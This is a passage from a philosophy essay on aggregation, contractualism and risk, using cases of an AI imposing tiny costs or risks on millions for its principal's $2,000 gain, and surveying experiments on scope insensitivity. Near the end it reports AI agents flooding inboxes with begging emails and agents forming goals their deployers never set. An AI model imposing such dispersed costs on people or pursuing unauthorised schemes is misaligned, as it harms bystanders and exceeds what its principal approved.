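Scanlon originally held that we should not discount a burden by the chance that nobody will bear it. On that view, the person the smoke kills can reject any principle that permits the AI to burn the waste, because she loses her life and the principal would lose only $2,000. This reasoning is natural in Case D, but it also seems to forbid driving, building bridges and vaccinating children.

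A more moderate version discounts the worst complaint by the chance that anyone will have it. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, proposes that we may choose one option over another if and only if the expected strongest complaint against the first is no stronger than the expected strongest complaint against the second. A single car trip is then no problem, because a one-in-10-million chance of killing someone counts as a loss of only $1. Case D is still wrong, because the expected strongest complaint is equivalent to a loss of $6.3 million.

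But the result now depends on whether people would die together or separately. Steuwer (2021) shows this in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* with a series of cases about California. The table applies his idea to the smoke.

| How the smoke kills | Chance of any death | Expected deaths | Largest expected cost | Expected largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one random person dies | 100% | 1 | $1 | $10 million |
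| Each person faces an independent risk (Case D) | 63% | 1 | $1 | $6.3 million |
| Everyone dies or nobody does | 1 in 10 million | 1 | $1 | $1 |

In the last row the expected largest cost is only $1, so the ex post version of the largest-cost limit lets the AI risk killing the whole city for $2,000. An ex post theorist could instead treat all three rows alike because each has one expected death. But each person in the last row has only a tiny complaint, so the theorist would have to add the complaints up to forbid the act. Steuwer asks why we may not then also add up the football viewers' complaints against Jones in the transmitter room.

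He also shows that the answer can depend on who makes the decision, even when this changes nobody's risk or benefit. In another example, polluted water will cause every Californian to lose a little finger unless officials release a chemical that gives each person an independent one-in-40-million risk of death. If the state decides for all 40 million residents, there is a 63 per cent chance that somebody dies, and releasing the chemical may be wrong on the ex post view. If each county decides for itself, a county of 450,000 people has only about a 1 per cent chance of a death, and the release may be permissible on the ex post view there and in every other small county.

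In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen tries to combine the two approaches by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. In Case D, the residents who survive would then also have a complaint, though a far smaller one than that of anyone who dies.

### Can contractualism allow ordinary risks without adding?

Fried uses a dilemma about these two approaches to argue that contractualists cannot avoid aggregation. If people judge a principle by its actual effects on them, somebody can veto almost any principle, a result she calls "moral gridlock", borrowing John Broome's phrase. If they judge it by their prospects and don't know whether they will be among the unlucky, each person prefers the principle with the best expected results for themselves. When everyone has similar prospects, that is roughly the principle with the best total results.

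Fried is right about risks that everyone imposes and bears. But she recognises that her argument assumes possible gains and losses are spread evenly, and in Case D one principal acts alone and gets the whole gain. An ex ante contractualist who judges that single act can therefore permit it, although someone who adds up the costs would forbid it.

The two views agree if everyone has the permission, as in the argument about everyone acting on the booking site. Once 2,000 people have burned their waste, each resident faces a one-in-5,000 risk of death, which is as bad as losing the $2,000 that a person gains from burning waste once. If all 10 million residents burned their waste, each would have about a 63 per cent chance of dying.

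Contractualists often try to avoid Fried's dilemma by judging an act by ex post complaints when it is certain to harm someone and by ex ante complaints when it is not. Fried objects that nearly every act is uncertain to cause harm if we consider it alone, but nearly certain to do so if we consider it as part of a long enough series. Burning waste once, as in Case D, leaves a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies, but burning it ten times leaves a chance of less than 1 in 20,000. It is hard to see why the same act should face a different test when it is part of a series.

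She also discusses a case of Sophia Reibetanz's in which a hundred labourers are working in a field with an unexploded mine. One person can disarm the mine but will catch pneumonia if he does. If he doesn't, one of the labourers will suffer an injury ten times as bad as pneumonia, but nobody knows which one. If we discount each labourer's complaint to reflect the one-in-100 chance of injury, it is only a tenth as strong as his, so he may leave the mine alone. Even contractualists find that unacceptable.

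Scanlon allows useful but risky projects if reasonable precautions are taken. In Case D, treating the waste is an obvious precaution, and it costs only $2,000. But we still have to explain why $2,000 is a reasonable price. It is 2,000 times what the precaution is worth to any one resident beforehand, but far less than the $10 million it is worth to all of them together. Fried suspects that standards of reasonable care amount to comparing totals in this way.

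#### Compensation

Even when it is permissible to impose a risk, we may still owe something to the people it harms. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. In Case D, paying every resident $1 beforehand would cost the principal $10 million, and paying $10 million for each death afterwards would cost him the same on average. He makes only $2,000 from the act, so he could not afford either. A principle that lets people impose risks only if they can compensate the victims would therefore forbid the act in Case D.

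### Luckless and doomed victims

Steuwer defends a version of the ex ante view that discounts complaints by *objective* risk, meaning how open the outcome really is, rather than by our uncertainty about it. In his first example, a comet threatens to infect and kill millions of people. The government can stop it either in a way that will make Bob Johnson, a Florida resident, lose his leg, or in a way that will kill one of 40 million Californians.

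Suppose first that the second method releases dust that kills only a person with a certain genetic predisposition, and that exactly one Californian has it. Nobody knows who she is, but she is certain to die if the government releases the dust. Steuwer therefore gives her the full complaint against death, and Bob must lose his leg. Now suppose instead that a genuinely random device will pick the victim. Before the government acts, no Californian has more than a one-in-40-million risk of death, so Steuwer thinks the government may save Bob's leg.

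Steuwer calls the first victim doomed and the second luckless. We can tell a luckless victim that she had an excellent chance of survival, while a doomed one never had any. To show that this matters, he retells a story about a Second World War air base where only a quarter of the pilots were expected to survive their missions. Another plan would have sent half of them on one-way flights and spared the rest. This would have doubled each pilot's chance of survival before anyone was selected, but the base rejected it, rightly in Steuwer's view, because half the pilots would have taken off with no chance of coming back.

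Under Steuwer's distinction, the verdict in Case D depends on how the smoke kills. If it kills by causing random mutations, each resident has a complaint worth only $1, and the largest-cost limit permits the AI to burn the waste. If it kills only people with a rare gene, and exactly one resident has that gene, her complaint is worth $10 million and the AI may not burn the waste. If we don't know whether anyone has the gene, we also need a rule for discounting the complaint of a person who may not exist.

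Steuwer counts an outcome as random if it is open at the level at which people choose and act, and he thinks most traffic deaths are random in this sense. This can be true even if physics already settles who will die.

His appeal to luck is less convincing in Case D than in his own examples. A fair lottery can justify a loss when somebody has to lose, and in all his main cases the government must harm someone to prevent a catastrophe. In Case D nobody has to die, because the principal could pay for the treatment, so it would be little consolation to a resident who dies that the smoke gave everyone else the same chance of dying.

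Steuwer also accepts that the government may save Bob's leg even if the random device would kill ten Californians. He compares this to obeying a constraint, and like many defenders of constraints, he allows exceptions when enough is at stake. The principal's $2,000 is a much weaker reason than Bob's leg, but under the largest-cost limit both far outweigh any resident's complaint.

### Can small risks of death add up?

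Francis accepts limited aggregation and asks how it should treat risk. In his main example, 100 Texans are certain to die, and there is a one-in-10,000 chance that all 8 million New Yorkers will die. We can either save the Texans or remove the risk to New York, which would save 800 lives on average. He argues in five steps that the New Yorkers' claims count.

1. If Ted is certain to suffer some harm, and a random draw will pick 800 of 8 million New Yorkers to suffer the same harm, we ought to help the 800 and not Ted.
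2. This is because the New Yorkers' claims are relevant to Ted's, although each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmed.
3. The strength and relevance of a person's claim cannot depend on how many other claims we would satisfy along with it.
4. So a New Yorker's claim would still be relevant if she were the only one at risk, or if all the New Yorkers would share the same fate.
5. A claim against even a small risk of a harm is therefore always relevant to a claim against the certainty of that harm.

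Frick can accept the first step and reject the second, because he thinks other reasons require us to save the 800. An ex post theorist is more likely to reject the third step. Francis defends that step with a lottery of 100 million tickets, one of which will kill whoever holds it. Ninety-nine million people hold one ticket each, and 99 million others are about to break a finger. We can either stop the lottery or prevent the broken fingers. Since somebody will almost certainly die, the ex post view implies that the broken fingers don't count. But suppose Bill is the only person in the lottery, still with one ticket. We may then prevent the broken fingers, just as we may drive somebody with a broken finger to hospital at a tiny risk to pedestrians. Bill faces the same risk in both lotteries, so Francis thinks Bill's claim can't be what makes the broken fingers irrelevant in the first.

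Francis's own theory separates two questions that the relevance limit treats as one. The worst harm a person might suffer determines whether her claim counts, and her expected loss determines how much it counts and whether it can exclude other people's claims. In Case D each resident might lose a life worth $10 million, far above the $20 threshold, so every claim counts. Each claim is worth $1, and together they come to $10 million, so the AI may not burn the waste. With *M* at 10, it may expose at most 20,000 people to the smoke.

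Steuwer objects to letting tiny risks count in this way. Suppose we can save only one of two people from death, and saving the second would require an ambulance, which puts someone else at a tiny risk. If that risk is relevant to a death, we must save the first person, and the second loses any chance of rescue because of a risk we would normally ignore. This is a real problem for Francis's theory, but it seems smaller than the problem of permitting Case D.

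### Horton's argument from risk

In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020), Horton argues that cases of risk show that no version of limited aggregation can be adequate. On Francis's theory, no number of migraines can outweigh a death if we know who will die. But if one randomly selected Californian will die, each Californian's claim is too small to exclude the migraines, so enough migraines outweigh the death. Horton thinks it would be bizarre to prevent the death rather than any number of migraines when we know who will die, but not when we don't know yet. This argument is separate from his dilemma about adding people to two groups, which Hart tries to answer.

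Francis answers that a person who is certain to die has a powerful complaint, and that nobody has such a complaint when the victim will be random. To show that many people already treat the two cases differently, he gives the example of in-flight entertainment systems, on which airlines and their suppliers spend $3 billion to $10 billion a year. If these systems cause air pollution in proportion to their share of the world economy, making them kills 100 to 330 people a year. It is far from obvious that we should stop making them. But if making them released a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy each year, the case for stopping would seem much stronger.

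The example shows that people see a difference, but perhaps they shouldn't. Fried thinks we react more strongly to harm that is certain mainly because the immediate death of a known person is so vivid. If she is right, our reaction to the allergy victims is little reason to think their lives matter more than those of people who die from polluted air.

Horton's argument also uses cases in which someone makes many decisions. An example that is not his shows why such cases are difficult. Suppose that 10 million people each have a migraine and a one-in-10-million risk of death, and that a doctor can treat only one of the two in each patient. For any one patient, it makes sense to treat the migraine. If the doctor does this for everyone, she cures 10 million migraines and on average lets one person die. That is hard to accept if we also think that no number of migraines outweighs a death.

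Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the problem does not depend on risk, because the same conflict arises when every outcome is certain. He argues that limited aggregation conflicts with some principles about making several choices over time, and that those principles also conflict with common judgments about when people may favour themselves. The earlier example of the 20,000 bookings is a conflict of this kind that involves no risk.

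### The three limits in Case D

Case D is a poor test of whether unlikely, serious costs differ from certain, trivial ones, because its total cost is 200 times Case A's. To compare them fairly, we can reduce each resident's risk to one in 2 billion, which is worth half a cent, the same as a lost second. The chance that the smoke kills anybody is then about one in 200. The principal still gains $2,000, *M* is 10, *K* is 1 and *r* is 1/100.

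| | Case A: everyone loses a second | Everyone faces a one-in-2-billion risk of death | Case D: everyone faces a one-in-10-million risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total-cost limit | Forbids: $50,000 | Forbids: $50,000 | Forbids: $10 million |
| Largest-cost limit, ex ante | Permits: half a cent | Permits: half a cent | Permits: $1 |
| Largest-cost limit, ex post | Permits: half a cent | Forbids: about $50,000 | Forbids: $6.3 million |
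| Relevance limit, ex ante | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Relevance limit, on Francis's theory | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |

The total-cost limit and the two ex ante versions treat a lost second like a risk of the same value. Only the ex post version of the largest-cost limit and Francis's version of the relevance limit treat them differently. These two versions suit people who think that lost seconds never add up to anything important but that the AI may not risk 10 million lives for $2,000.

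The total-cost limit can explain much of the difference between Case A and Case D without a special rule for serious harms, because burning the waste is 200 times as costly. It also permits ordinary driving. If a trip costs other people $1 in expected deaths, a driver with a multiplier of 10 may take it as long as it is worth at least 10 cents to her.

The two kinds of cost are hard to separate in Francis's version, because a trivial delay can also carry a remote risk of death. A visitor who books a medical appointment a second later might, very rarely, get it too late. If we count only that risk, 10 million delays reach the $20,000 limit once each has a one-in-5-billion chance of killing someone. The relevance limit would then forbid Case A too, but we couldn't tell whether it does, because nobody could measure a risk that small.

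## Do people overlook small costs spread over many, and what would that show?

Much of the case for the largest-cost and relevance limits comes from judgments about examples. Most people in Voorhoeve's survey, for instance, would not let any number of headaches outweigh a death. Such judgments are weaker evidence if people generally pay little attention to how many others are affected, and several experiments suggest that many of us do.

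### Games with many payers

Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2017), in *One, Two, Many*, studied choices with the same structure as Case A. One person, the decider, chooses how many units of a good to provide. Each unit benefits the decider, a poorer person (the receiver), or both, and takes something from every member of a group of payers. The researchers varied the number of payers.

*Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off* (2016), the researchers' own summary, describes groups of 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 payers. Deciders provided less of the good with four payers than with one, but on average they provided as much with 32 payers as with four. In one game, each unit gave one point to the decider and one to the receiver, and took one point from every payer. With 32 payers, deciders provided an average of 5.6 units, so the decider and receiver together gained 11.2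 points and the payers together lost 179.2.

Selfishness doesn't explain why deciders ignored the number of payers, because they also ignored it when they had nothing to gain. About 40 per cent of subjects were not completely selfish but ignored the number of payers when only the decider benefited, and about as many did so when only the receiver benefited. (The researchers write "only the decider benefits" for both figures, but one must refer to the receiver.) They estimate that about 65 per cent ignored the number in at least one of these cases. Some of these people were otherwise generous. About a quarter of those who gave the receiver the most when they had to pay for it themselves took the maximum from the payers when the costs were large and dispersed.

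This behaviour doesn't fit the relevance limit. Each payer loses as much as the decider gains, so every payer's loss is large enough to count. With 32 payers, each unit costs them 32 points in total. If *M* is 10, the decider may impose at most 10 points of cost to gain one point herself, or 20 if she may also count the receiver's gain. The relevance and total-cost limits therefore both forbid her to provide any units, and only the largest-cost limit permits it. But the largest-cost limit gives her no reason to provide fewer units with four payers than with one, and most groups of deciders did provide fewer on average.

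The games also record what people did, which may differ from what they thought was permissible. A decider who stands to gain may knowingly take more than she thinks she should. That explanation is less likely when only the receiver gains.

### Did they know the total?

*Us and Them* (Kesternich, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2013), an earlier paper by the same team, tested 383 students in Munich with groups of 1, 3, 6 or 40 payers. The students saw each payer's payoff and the whole group's payoff on screen before deciding. They also had to answer two questions correctly to show that they understood the game.

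In one version, the decider had 15 tokens whatever she chose. The receiver started with 5 tokens and gained one for each unit the decider provided, while each payer started with 15 and lost one per unit. Students provided an average of 4.98 units with one payer, and about 3.40 with three, six or 40. With 40 payers, the receiver gained on average 3.40 tokens and the payers lost 136 in total.

The researchers had used other games to classify the students by their main motive. The table shows how many units each type provided in this version.

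| Main motive | Share of students | 1 payer | 3 payers | 6 payers | 40 payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising their own payoff | 60.6% | 4.88 | 3.52 | 3.32 | 2.94 |
| Raising the lowest payoff | 31.5% | 5.00 | 3.69 | 4.42 | 4.61 |
| Raising the total payoff | 7.9% | 5.63 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 1.60 |

Students in the second row had a good reason to ignore the number of payers. However many payers there are, providing five units leaves the receiver and each payer with 10 tokens, which is the best result for whoever is worst off. Students who cared most about the total provided very little once there were three payers, but there were only about 30 of them in the whole experiment.

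The first row is harder to explain. These students had nothing to gain in this version, and they responded when the number of payers rose from one to three. But when it rose from six to 40, they provided only 11 per cent less, which could be due to chance. They seem to have cared about the payers, but not much about how many there were.

Kesternich and colleagues also varied how many payers shared a fixed total cost of 1.5 tokens per unit. Students provided about 27 per cent more when six payers shared this cost than when one payer bore all of it. Failure to notice a larger total can't explain the difference, because the total cost of a unit was the same. The students seem to have thought it less bad to take a little from each of several people than a lot from one, as the largest-cost limit suggests.

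#### Imagining one typical payer

Schumacher and colleagues suggest that we think about other people's losses by putting ourselves in their position. We can imagine being one payer but not 32 at once, so we imagine a typical member of the group and forget how many others there are.

Contractualists recommend something very similar when they ask us to consider an act from each person's standpoint, one person at a time. They can therefore see this as good moral reasoning, though a defender of the total-cost limit would see it as a blind spot. The experiments show that many people reason this way, but not that they would defend it if someone pointed it out.

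There is some evidence that people take group size into account when they see groups of different sizes. Each student in Munich saw only one group size. Kesternich and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by James Andreoni, in which the same people chose how much to give to groups of different sizes. Giving a fixed amount to each person became more valuable to the giver as the group grew, though not in proportion. Andreoni estimated that giving *x* to each of *n* people was worth as much to the giver as giving *n*^0.68 × *x* to one person, so doubling the group made the gift about 1.6 times as valuable.

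Nobody has tested this formula on groups of millions, but if we apply it to Case A, ten million losses of half a cent count as about $290 instead of $50,000. With *M* at 10, the AI could delay about 5 billion people before reaching the limit of $20,000. So someone could take every loss into account and still permit Case A, as long as each additional loss counted for less than the one before.

### More victims and less blame

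Judging an act *less* severely because it has more victims is harder to defend. Nordgren and McDonnell (2011) report this pattern in *The Scope-Severity Paradox*. Participants in one study thought a financial fraud was worse, and deserved more punishment, when it had three victims than when it had thirty. The researchers also looked at ten years of real jury verdicts and found that juries imposed higher punitive damages on defendants who had harmed fewer people, according to their abstract, quoted in the online post *scope insensitivity in juries*.

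None of the three limits could justify treating thirty equal losses as less bad than three. Under the largest-cost limit, the two are equally bad. Nordgren and McDonnell explain the effect by saying that we sympathise more with victims we can picture as individuals, and they found that it shrank when they made one member of the larger group easier to identify.

In *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved*, Konis, Haran and colleagues (2016) found a similar effect with different stories. They asked 127 people about a dentist who goes fishing and postpones the appointments of patients in pain.

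| Patients affected | Fair compensation for each | Compensation for all of them | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,562 | $2,562 | 5.72 |
| 3 | $981 | $2,943 | 3.23 |
| 10 | $1,444 | $14,440 | 4.15 |

Support for sanctions was lower with several patients than with one, but the difference between three patients and ten was small enough to be due to chance. The third column multiplies the average compensation by the number of patients. It shows that people who read about ten patients wanted the dentist to pay far more in total than people who read about one. They therefore gave the extra patients some weight, but they didn't support punishing him more.

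This may have an innocent explanation, since a dentist with only one patient could easily have treated him before leaving. Konis and colleagues therefore tried a second story, in which a financial adviser leaves work early and each client loses $2,500. He could have avoided the loss just as easily with five clients as with one. The 91 participants still thought a client suffered more, and the adviser was guiltier, when there was only one client.

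In a third experiment, the researchers deceived 81 students about how well they had done on a task. Students who thought they were the only victims felt worse than those who knew that others had been deceived too. If sharing a misfortune makes it easier to bear, it is reasonable to award each victim less. But each victim's loss would have to shrink a great deal before ten losses became less serious than one.

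These samples are small, and the effect may not extend to every kind of group. Grolleau, Ibanez and Mzoughi (2020), in *Is a 'Bad Individual' more Condemnable than Several 'Bad Individuals'?*, asked 779 people in France about frauds committed by one, two or thirty people, and found no clear sign that respondents judged an offender more leniently when there were more offenders. This doesn't contradict the other results, because the number of victims stayed the same.

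The order of the questions can also matter. According to *Reluctance to Downplay Harm* (2022), people condemn two wrongs more equally if they judge the greater one first, because they are reluctant to condemn the lesser one less. Someone who thought the number of victims was irrelevant would have no reason to answer differently when the order changed.

### "What if everybody did that?"

People don't always overlook the combined effects of many acts. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) studies acts that are harmless when a few people do them but disastrous when many do.

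In the main story, 20 people on holiday fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. Nothing bad will happen if fewer than three people use it, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others have no interest in catching more fish. In another, they would all like to use the hook but have decided not to because they are worried about the fish.

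John's act has the same effects in both versions. Yet across 608 participants who read this story or a similar one, 76 per cent thought the act was acceptable when nobody else was interested, and only 44 per cent when everybody was. This fits Scanlon's view that the number of people who would want to use a permission matters, as in his example of driving through Harvard Square at 5 a.m.

Perhaps the participants thought that John was breaking an informal norm. To test this, the researchers gave another 250 people a story in which the others avoid the hook because they prefer traditional fishing. When widespread use of the hook would destroy the fish, 51 per cent thought John could use it. When the hook would do no damage however many people used it, 93 per cent thought he could, although the others avoided it in both versions.

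Not everybody reasons like this. In a further experiment, participants judged versions of the story that differed in the number of interested people. Of these participants, 55 per cent found John's act acceptable in every version and 18 per cent found it acceptable in none. Only the remaining 27 per cent changed their answers, mostly at the point where the fish would start to suffer if everyone interested used the hook.

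Case A differs from the fishing story because the first act already takes 10 million seconds from the visitors, and every further act takes as many again. Levine and colleagues treat such cases separately, with littering as their example, because a single act's own effects explain what is wrong with it. If people condemned Case A, we couldn't be sure that they had added up the lost seconds, because they might instead be imagining a site that everybody's AI floods with requests, as in the earlier argument about a permission that everyone uses.

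Levine and colleagues also tested a version in which John is a tour-boat operator who would lose nothing if the fish died. Participants still found his act less acceptable when many fishermen were interested in doing the same: 42 per cent accepted it, compared with 71 per cent otherwise. They were evidently thinking about everyone's losses, not just about whether John would regret letting everyone do the same.

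### Can we trust intuitions about large numbers?

Norcross's complaint about a life of 32 million years applies equally to enormous crowds. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* illustrates this with a stagehand who collapses just before an opera begins. Most of us think we should help him at once, however many viewers have to wait. But suppose there are a googol (10^100) viewers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. We picture much the same thing whether we try to imagine a trillion grains of sand or a googol. If we grasped the number, we might see the delay as a catastrophe.

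Difficulty imagining large numbers can't fully explain the experiments. Deciders stopped responding to the number of payers somewhere between one and four, and nobody has trouble understanding the difference between four people and 32. If they made a mistake, it was overlooking the number, which is easier to correct than an inability to imagine it.

The introduction to *Potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity* describes research in which people neglect quantity both when they buy things and when they help others. A shopper who ignores how much she is getting is not following a principle about the separateness of persons. The same habit probably plays some part in our judgments about large numbers of people.

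#### When nothing else is at stake

We may understand the number and still not think it matters. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* supports this reply with a version of the opera case in which nobody collapses. The performance starts a few minutes late because the stage manager was chatting and forgot to call the conductor. Even with a googol viewers, this seems unprofessional but not monstrous. Since this version has no sick stagehand, it is harder to explain our reaction by saying that his greater need distracts us from the viewers' losses.

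The paper compares moral importance with sprinting ability, an example it takes from Taurek. Usain Bolt can run faster than either of two ordinary people, but it makes no sense to ask whether their combined sprinting ability exceeds his. If the importance of what happens to different people also can't be added up, there is no total to overlook. The analogy doesn't settle the matter, because the distances runners cover do add up even though their speeds don't, and we still have to decide whether a lost second is more like a speed or a distance. The paper also concedes that a thousand deaths seem disastrous in a way that one death does not, which suggests that some losses do add up.

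The careless stage manager is a particular problem for the relevance limit. Under that limit, small costs count when no much larger claim competes with them, so his carelessness ought to be extremely serious. A defender could accept this and say that our intuitions about very large crowds are unreliable. But then it is hard to see why we should trust the same intuitions as a reason to ignore the crowd and help the stagehand. She could answer that she judges the stagehand's case by comparing him with each viewer, which doesn't require imagining the whole crowd. This is reasonable, but it leaves her with less support from intuition than she seemed to have.

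### What would tell the two explanations apart?

We could test whether people overlook the total cost or reject it by changing how they learn about it while keeping the choice the same. The table gives some tests based on Case A, with our own predictions.

| Test | If people overlook the number | If they think the total is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| The same person judges a delay to four people and to 10 million people, side by side | She is stricter about 10 million | Her answers are the same |
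| She first calculates that the visitors lose more than a year of full-time work | She becomes stricter | Her answer doesn't change |
| The AI delays one visitor by a second on each of 10 million occasions | She is still permissive | She objects, because one person bears the whole loss |

The last test is the most useful because both cases involve the same large number of losses and differ only in the number of victims. If people overlook 10 million losses to one visitor as readily as single losses to 10 million visitors, they probably have trouble with large numbers. If they object only when one visitor bears all the losses, their difficulty is not with large numbers as such.

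The other two tests are more likely to push people towards changing their answers. Someone who sees two group sizes side by side may guess that the researcher expects her to treat them differently, and may want to look consistent. If she changes her answer, it could therefore be due to this pressure, but an unchanged answer would be good evidence that she thinks the number is irrelevant.

Existing surveys come close to this. A later version of *Us and Them* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2014) describes a survey by Cowell and others that asked whether a poor person should lose £1 so that each of a number of rich people could gain £100. About half the respondents said no however many rich people there were, and the rest said yes if there were enough. Since the question was about the number, those who always said no can't simply have overlooked it. Voorhoeve's respondents also had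 to consider whether any number of headaches would be enough. So at least some people reject deciding by the total on reflection, though in Cowell's survey they may have done so because the person who would lose was poor.

Researchers could also separate the relevance limit from the largest-cost limit by varying the size of each loss. People who accept the relevance limit should start to care about the number of victims once each loss is large enough compared with the gain. The deciders in the payer games mostly didn't care about the number, even though each payer lost as much as the decider gained.

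None of these experiments tests a language model or addresses whether one person may gain $2,000 by delaying millions of others. A language model can multiply half a cent by 10 million, so a permissive answer would probably not come from an arithmetic error. But it has learned from human writing, and could repeat a human bias even while calculating the total correctly. The third test would therefore be more informative than asking it for the total.

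Even if people do overlook the total, it doesn't follow that the total should limit what they may do. We would only have less reason to trust the intuition that it shouldn't. Norcross's chain argument also depends on an intuition about large numbers, since he asks us to agree that billions of headaches are worse than one sprained ankle. Someone who distrusts all such intuitions can't rely on that step either. The argument about a permission that everyone uses is less vulnerable, because each person only has to consider losing 116 days of her own time.

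## What follows when an AI acts for a single person?

Hardly anyone could carry out Case A by hand. If, as before, one ordinary visit to the booking site delays the other 10 million visitors by a second in total, the principal would have to make 10 million visits to delay each of them by a second. At one visit every ten seconds, this would take him more than three years without sleep, and nobody would do that for $2,000. An AI could send the same requests in an afternoon for very little money.

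When contacting people costs money, senders have to be selective. A business that pays 50 cents to post each advertising letter stops when another would bring in less than that on average. A recipient who takes five seconds to throw the letter away loses 2.5 cents of her time at $18 an hour, so even the least profitable letter brings in 20 times what she loses. If a message costs only a hundredth of a cent to send, the business can continue until another would bring in only that much. The recipient of that last message still loses 2.5 cents of her time, which is 250 times what the message brings in.

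### Emails from AI agents

In a recent example, Koebler (2026) reported in September that AI agents from a company called iLands were doing useless tasks and then begging for money (*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*). Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes the agents emailing one writer half a dozen times in two days, offering to do the writer's research. They wanted money for tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

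In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo discusses a more polite email, signed "Christopher". The sender criticised the marketing of a publishing tool called Caveat, offered to turn the criticism into a short memo, disclosed that it was an AI, and added that "no is a complete answer".

At five seconds each, six emails take up half a minute of the recipient's time, worth 15 cents. But an email that discusses the recipient's own work probably takes longer to dismiss than an obvious advertisement. At a minute each, the six would take up time worth $1.80.

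We can't work out the total from one person's inbox, so suppose an agent sends a million emails. Each wastes five seconds of the recipient's time, and one recipient in 10,000 pays $20 for a memo. The principal receives $2,000, as in Case A, and the recipients lose $25,000 in total. The total-cost limit with *M* at 10 narrowly forbids this, while the largest-cost and relevance limits permit it. Only the total-cost limit gives the agent a reason to choose its recipients more carefully, because it would permit the emails if at least one recipient in 8,000 bought a memo.

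It isn't clear who the principal is in the iLands emails. Kgomo could not tell whether a person was using software to contact him or the software had decided to contact him on someone's behalf. If the agents spend what they earn on running themselves, they may not be favouring anyone's interests, in which case a permission to favour oneself can't justify the emails.

### Spam as a precedent

Researchers have measured the costs of ordinary spam more thoroughly. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The costs were about 100 times the revenue, compared with 25 times the gain in Case A. The estimate is for an older market that relied on botnets, or networks of hijacked computers, and doesn't measure what AI agents cost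 people today.

The ratio was also rough at the time. New Statesman quotes a passage from the article that puts the worldwide cost of spam at about $20 billion. If the figure covers only Americans, according to the abstract, the ratio leaves out everybody else's losses and is too low. It also compares the costs with the spammers' gross revenue, which must have been larger than their profits. But Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) argue that there is real demand for commercial spam that isn't deceptive or malicious, so not all the time people spent on it was wasted.

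Most of the $20 billion was lost time. According to Stop Junk Mail (2012), Rao and Reiley assumed that 1.2 per cent of 90 billion daily spam messages reached people's inboxes and that each took about five seconds to delete. Stop Junk Mail complains that they don't show how these assumptions lead to a cost of just under $14 billion. But the assumptions imply about 548 million hours a year, which gives that figure if an hour is worth about $25. At the $18 used in Case A, the lost time would be worth $9.9 billion, and the overall ratio would fall to roughly 80 to 1.

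The total-cost limit forbids spam at either ratio unless *M* is at least 80. We can work this out from the total cost and total revenue, without knowing the number of recipients.

The other limits depend on how much each person lost. If two billion people received equal shares of the spam that reached inboxes, each would have deleted about 197 messages a year, which takes 16 minutes and costs about $5. If a successful spammer made $200,000, the largest-cost limit permits the spam, because a typical recipient lost far less than that to all spammers combined. With *r* at 1/100, the relevance limit excludes losses below $2,000, so it permits the spam too. Few people would defend spam on these grounds, which counts somewhat against both limits, though many people may object to spam mainly because so much of it is fraudulent.

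A defender of the largest-cost limit might reply that some of the losses were large. According to the passage in New Statesman, email servers needed more than five times the capacity they would have needed without spam, so a big email provider may have lost much more than any spammer gained. But it would be strange if spam were wrong only because of what it did to email companies. A company also has no life that can go better or worse, and if we divide its loss among its shareholders and customers, each person's share may be tiny again.

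### Whose permission does the AI use?

We have assumed that the AI may do whatever its principal may do personally. This needs an argument because, as Parfit's answer to Taurek shows, a permission to favour oneself doesn't automatically extend to anyone else.

Bazargan-Forward (2018) argues that people can pass such permissions on. In his example, you and two strangers are drowning, and you may save yourself even if you could save the strangers instead. He argues that you can *vest* this permission in a proxy, so that she may save you although it would otherwise be wrong for her to leave the strangers. He considers how rights work more generally, and concludes that we can vest these permissions and have a right to do so, even though it might seem impossible because the permission is specifically about you and gives nobody else a reason to act.

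Property is a rough analogy. The owner of a garden decides who may walk in it and can authorise her gardener to let people in. The gardener then uses her right and doesn't need one of his own. Similarly, a proxy could use your permission to favour yourself, even if she has no permission of her own to favour you.

This is a much weaker claim than Taurek's, which allows any bystander to make the choice you could have made. If you haven't authorised the person on the bank, she has to save the two strangers.

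#### Forgoing a good and doing harm

In the drowning case, the proxy forgoes a greater good by leaving the two strangers, but she does nothing to harm them. Someone could accept that you can vest a permission to forgo a greater good and still deny that you can vest a permission to impose costs on other people. On that view, the AI could use its principal's permission in the Repair Case, where it would keep his $2,000 instead of paying to spare the visitors a delay, but not in Case A, where it causes the delay.

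The principal might reply that he could have written a simple program to send the same requests, and nobody would call that program a third party that needs its own permission. The visitors would wait just as long either way, so why should they have a stronger complaint because he used an AI?

This is a good reply if he told the AI exactly what to do, but it is less convincing if he only told it to make him some money. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that long-running agents may form intermediate goals that their deployers never specified. Even if people can vest a permission to impose costs, it is hard to see how the principal could have done so for a scheme he had never considered.

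Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask a similar question about online accounts, namely whether a user may have an automated proxy do what she may do by hand. They defend a limited right to delegate, which the user must be able to revoke and which can't exceed what her account allows. They also recognise that automation may increase the load on a site, and that the company providing the agent doesn't bear all the resulting costs.

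Case A shows why the comparison with acting by hand can mislead. The principal may be allowed to make any one of the 10 million visits himself, and the site may never have needed a rule against making them all because no human could. Even if he has a right to delegate each visit, it doesn't obviously follow that he may delegate all 10 million.

#### The AI as an impartial third party

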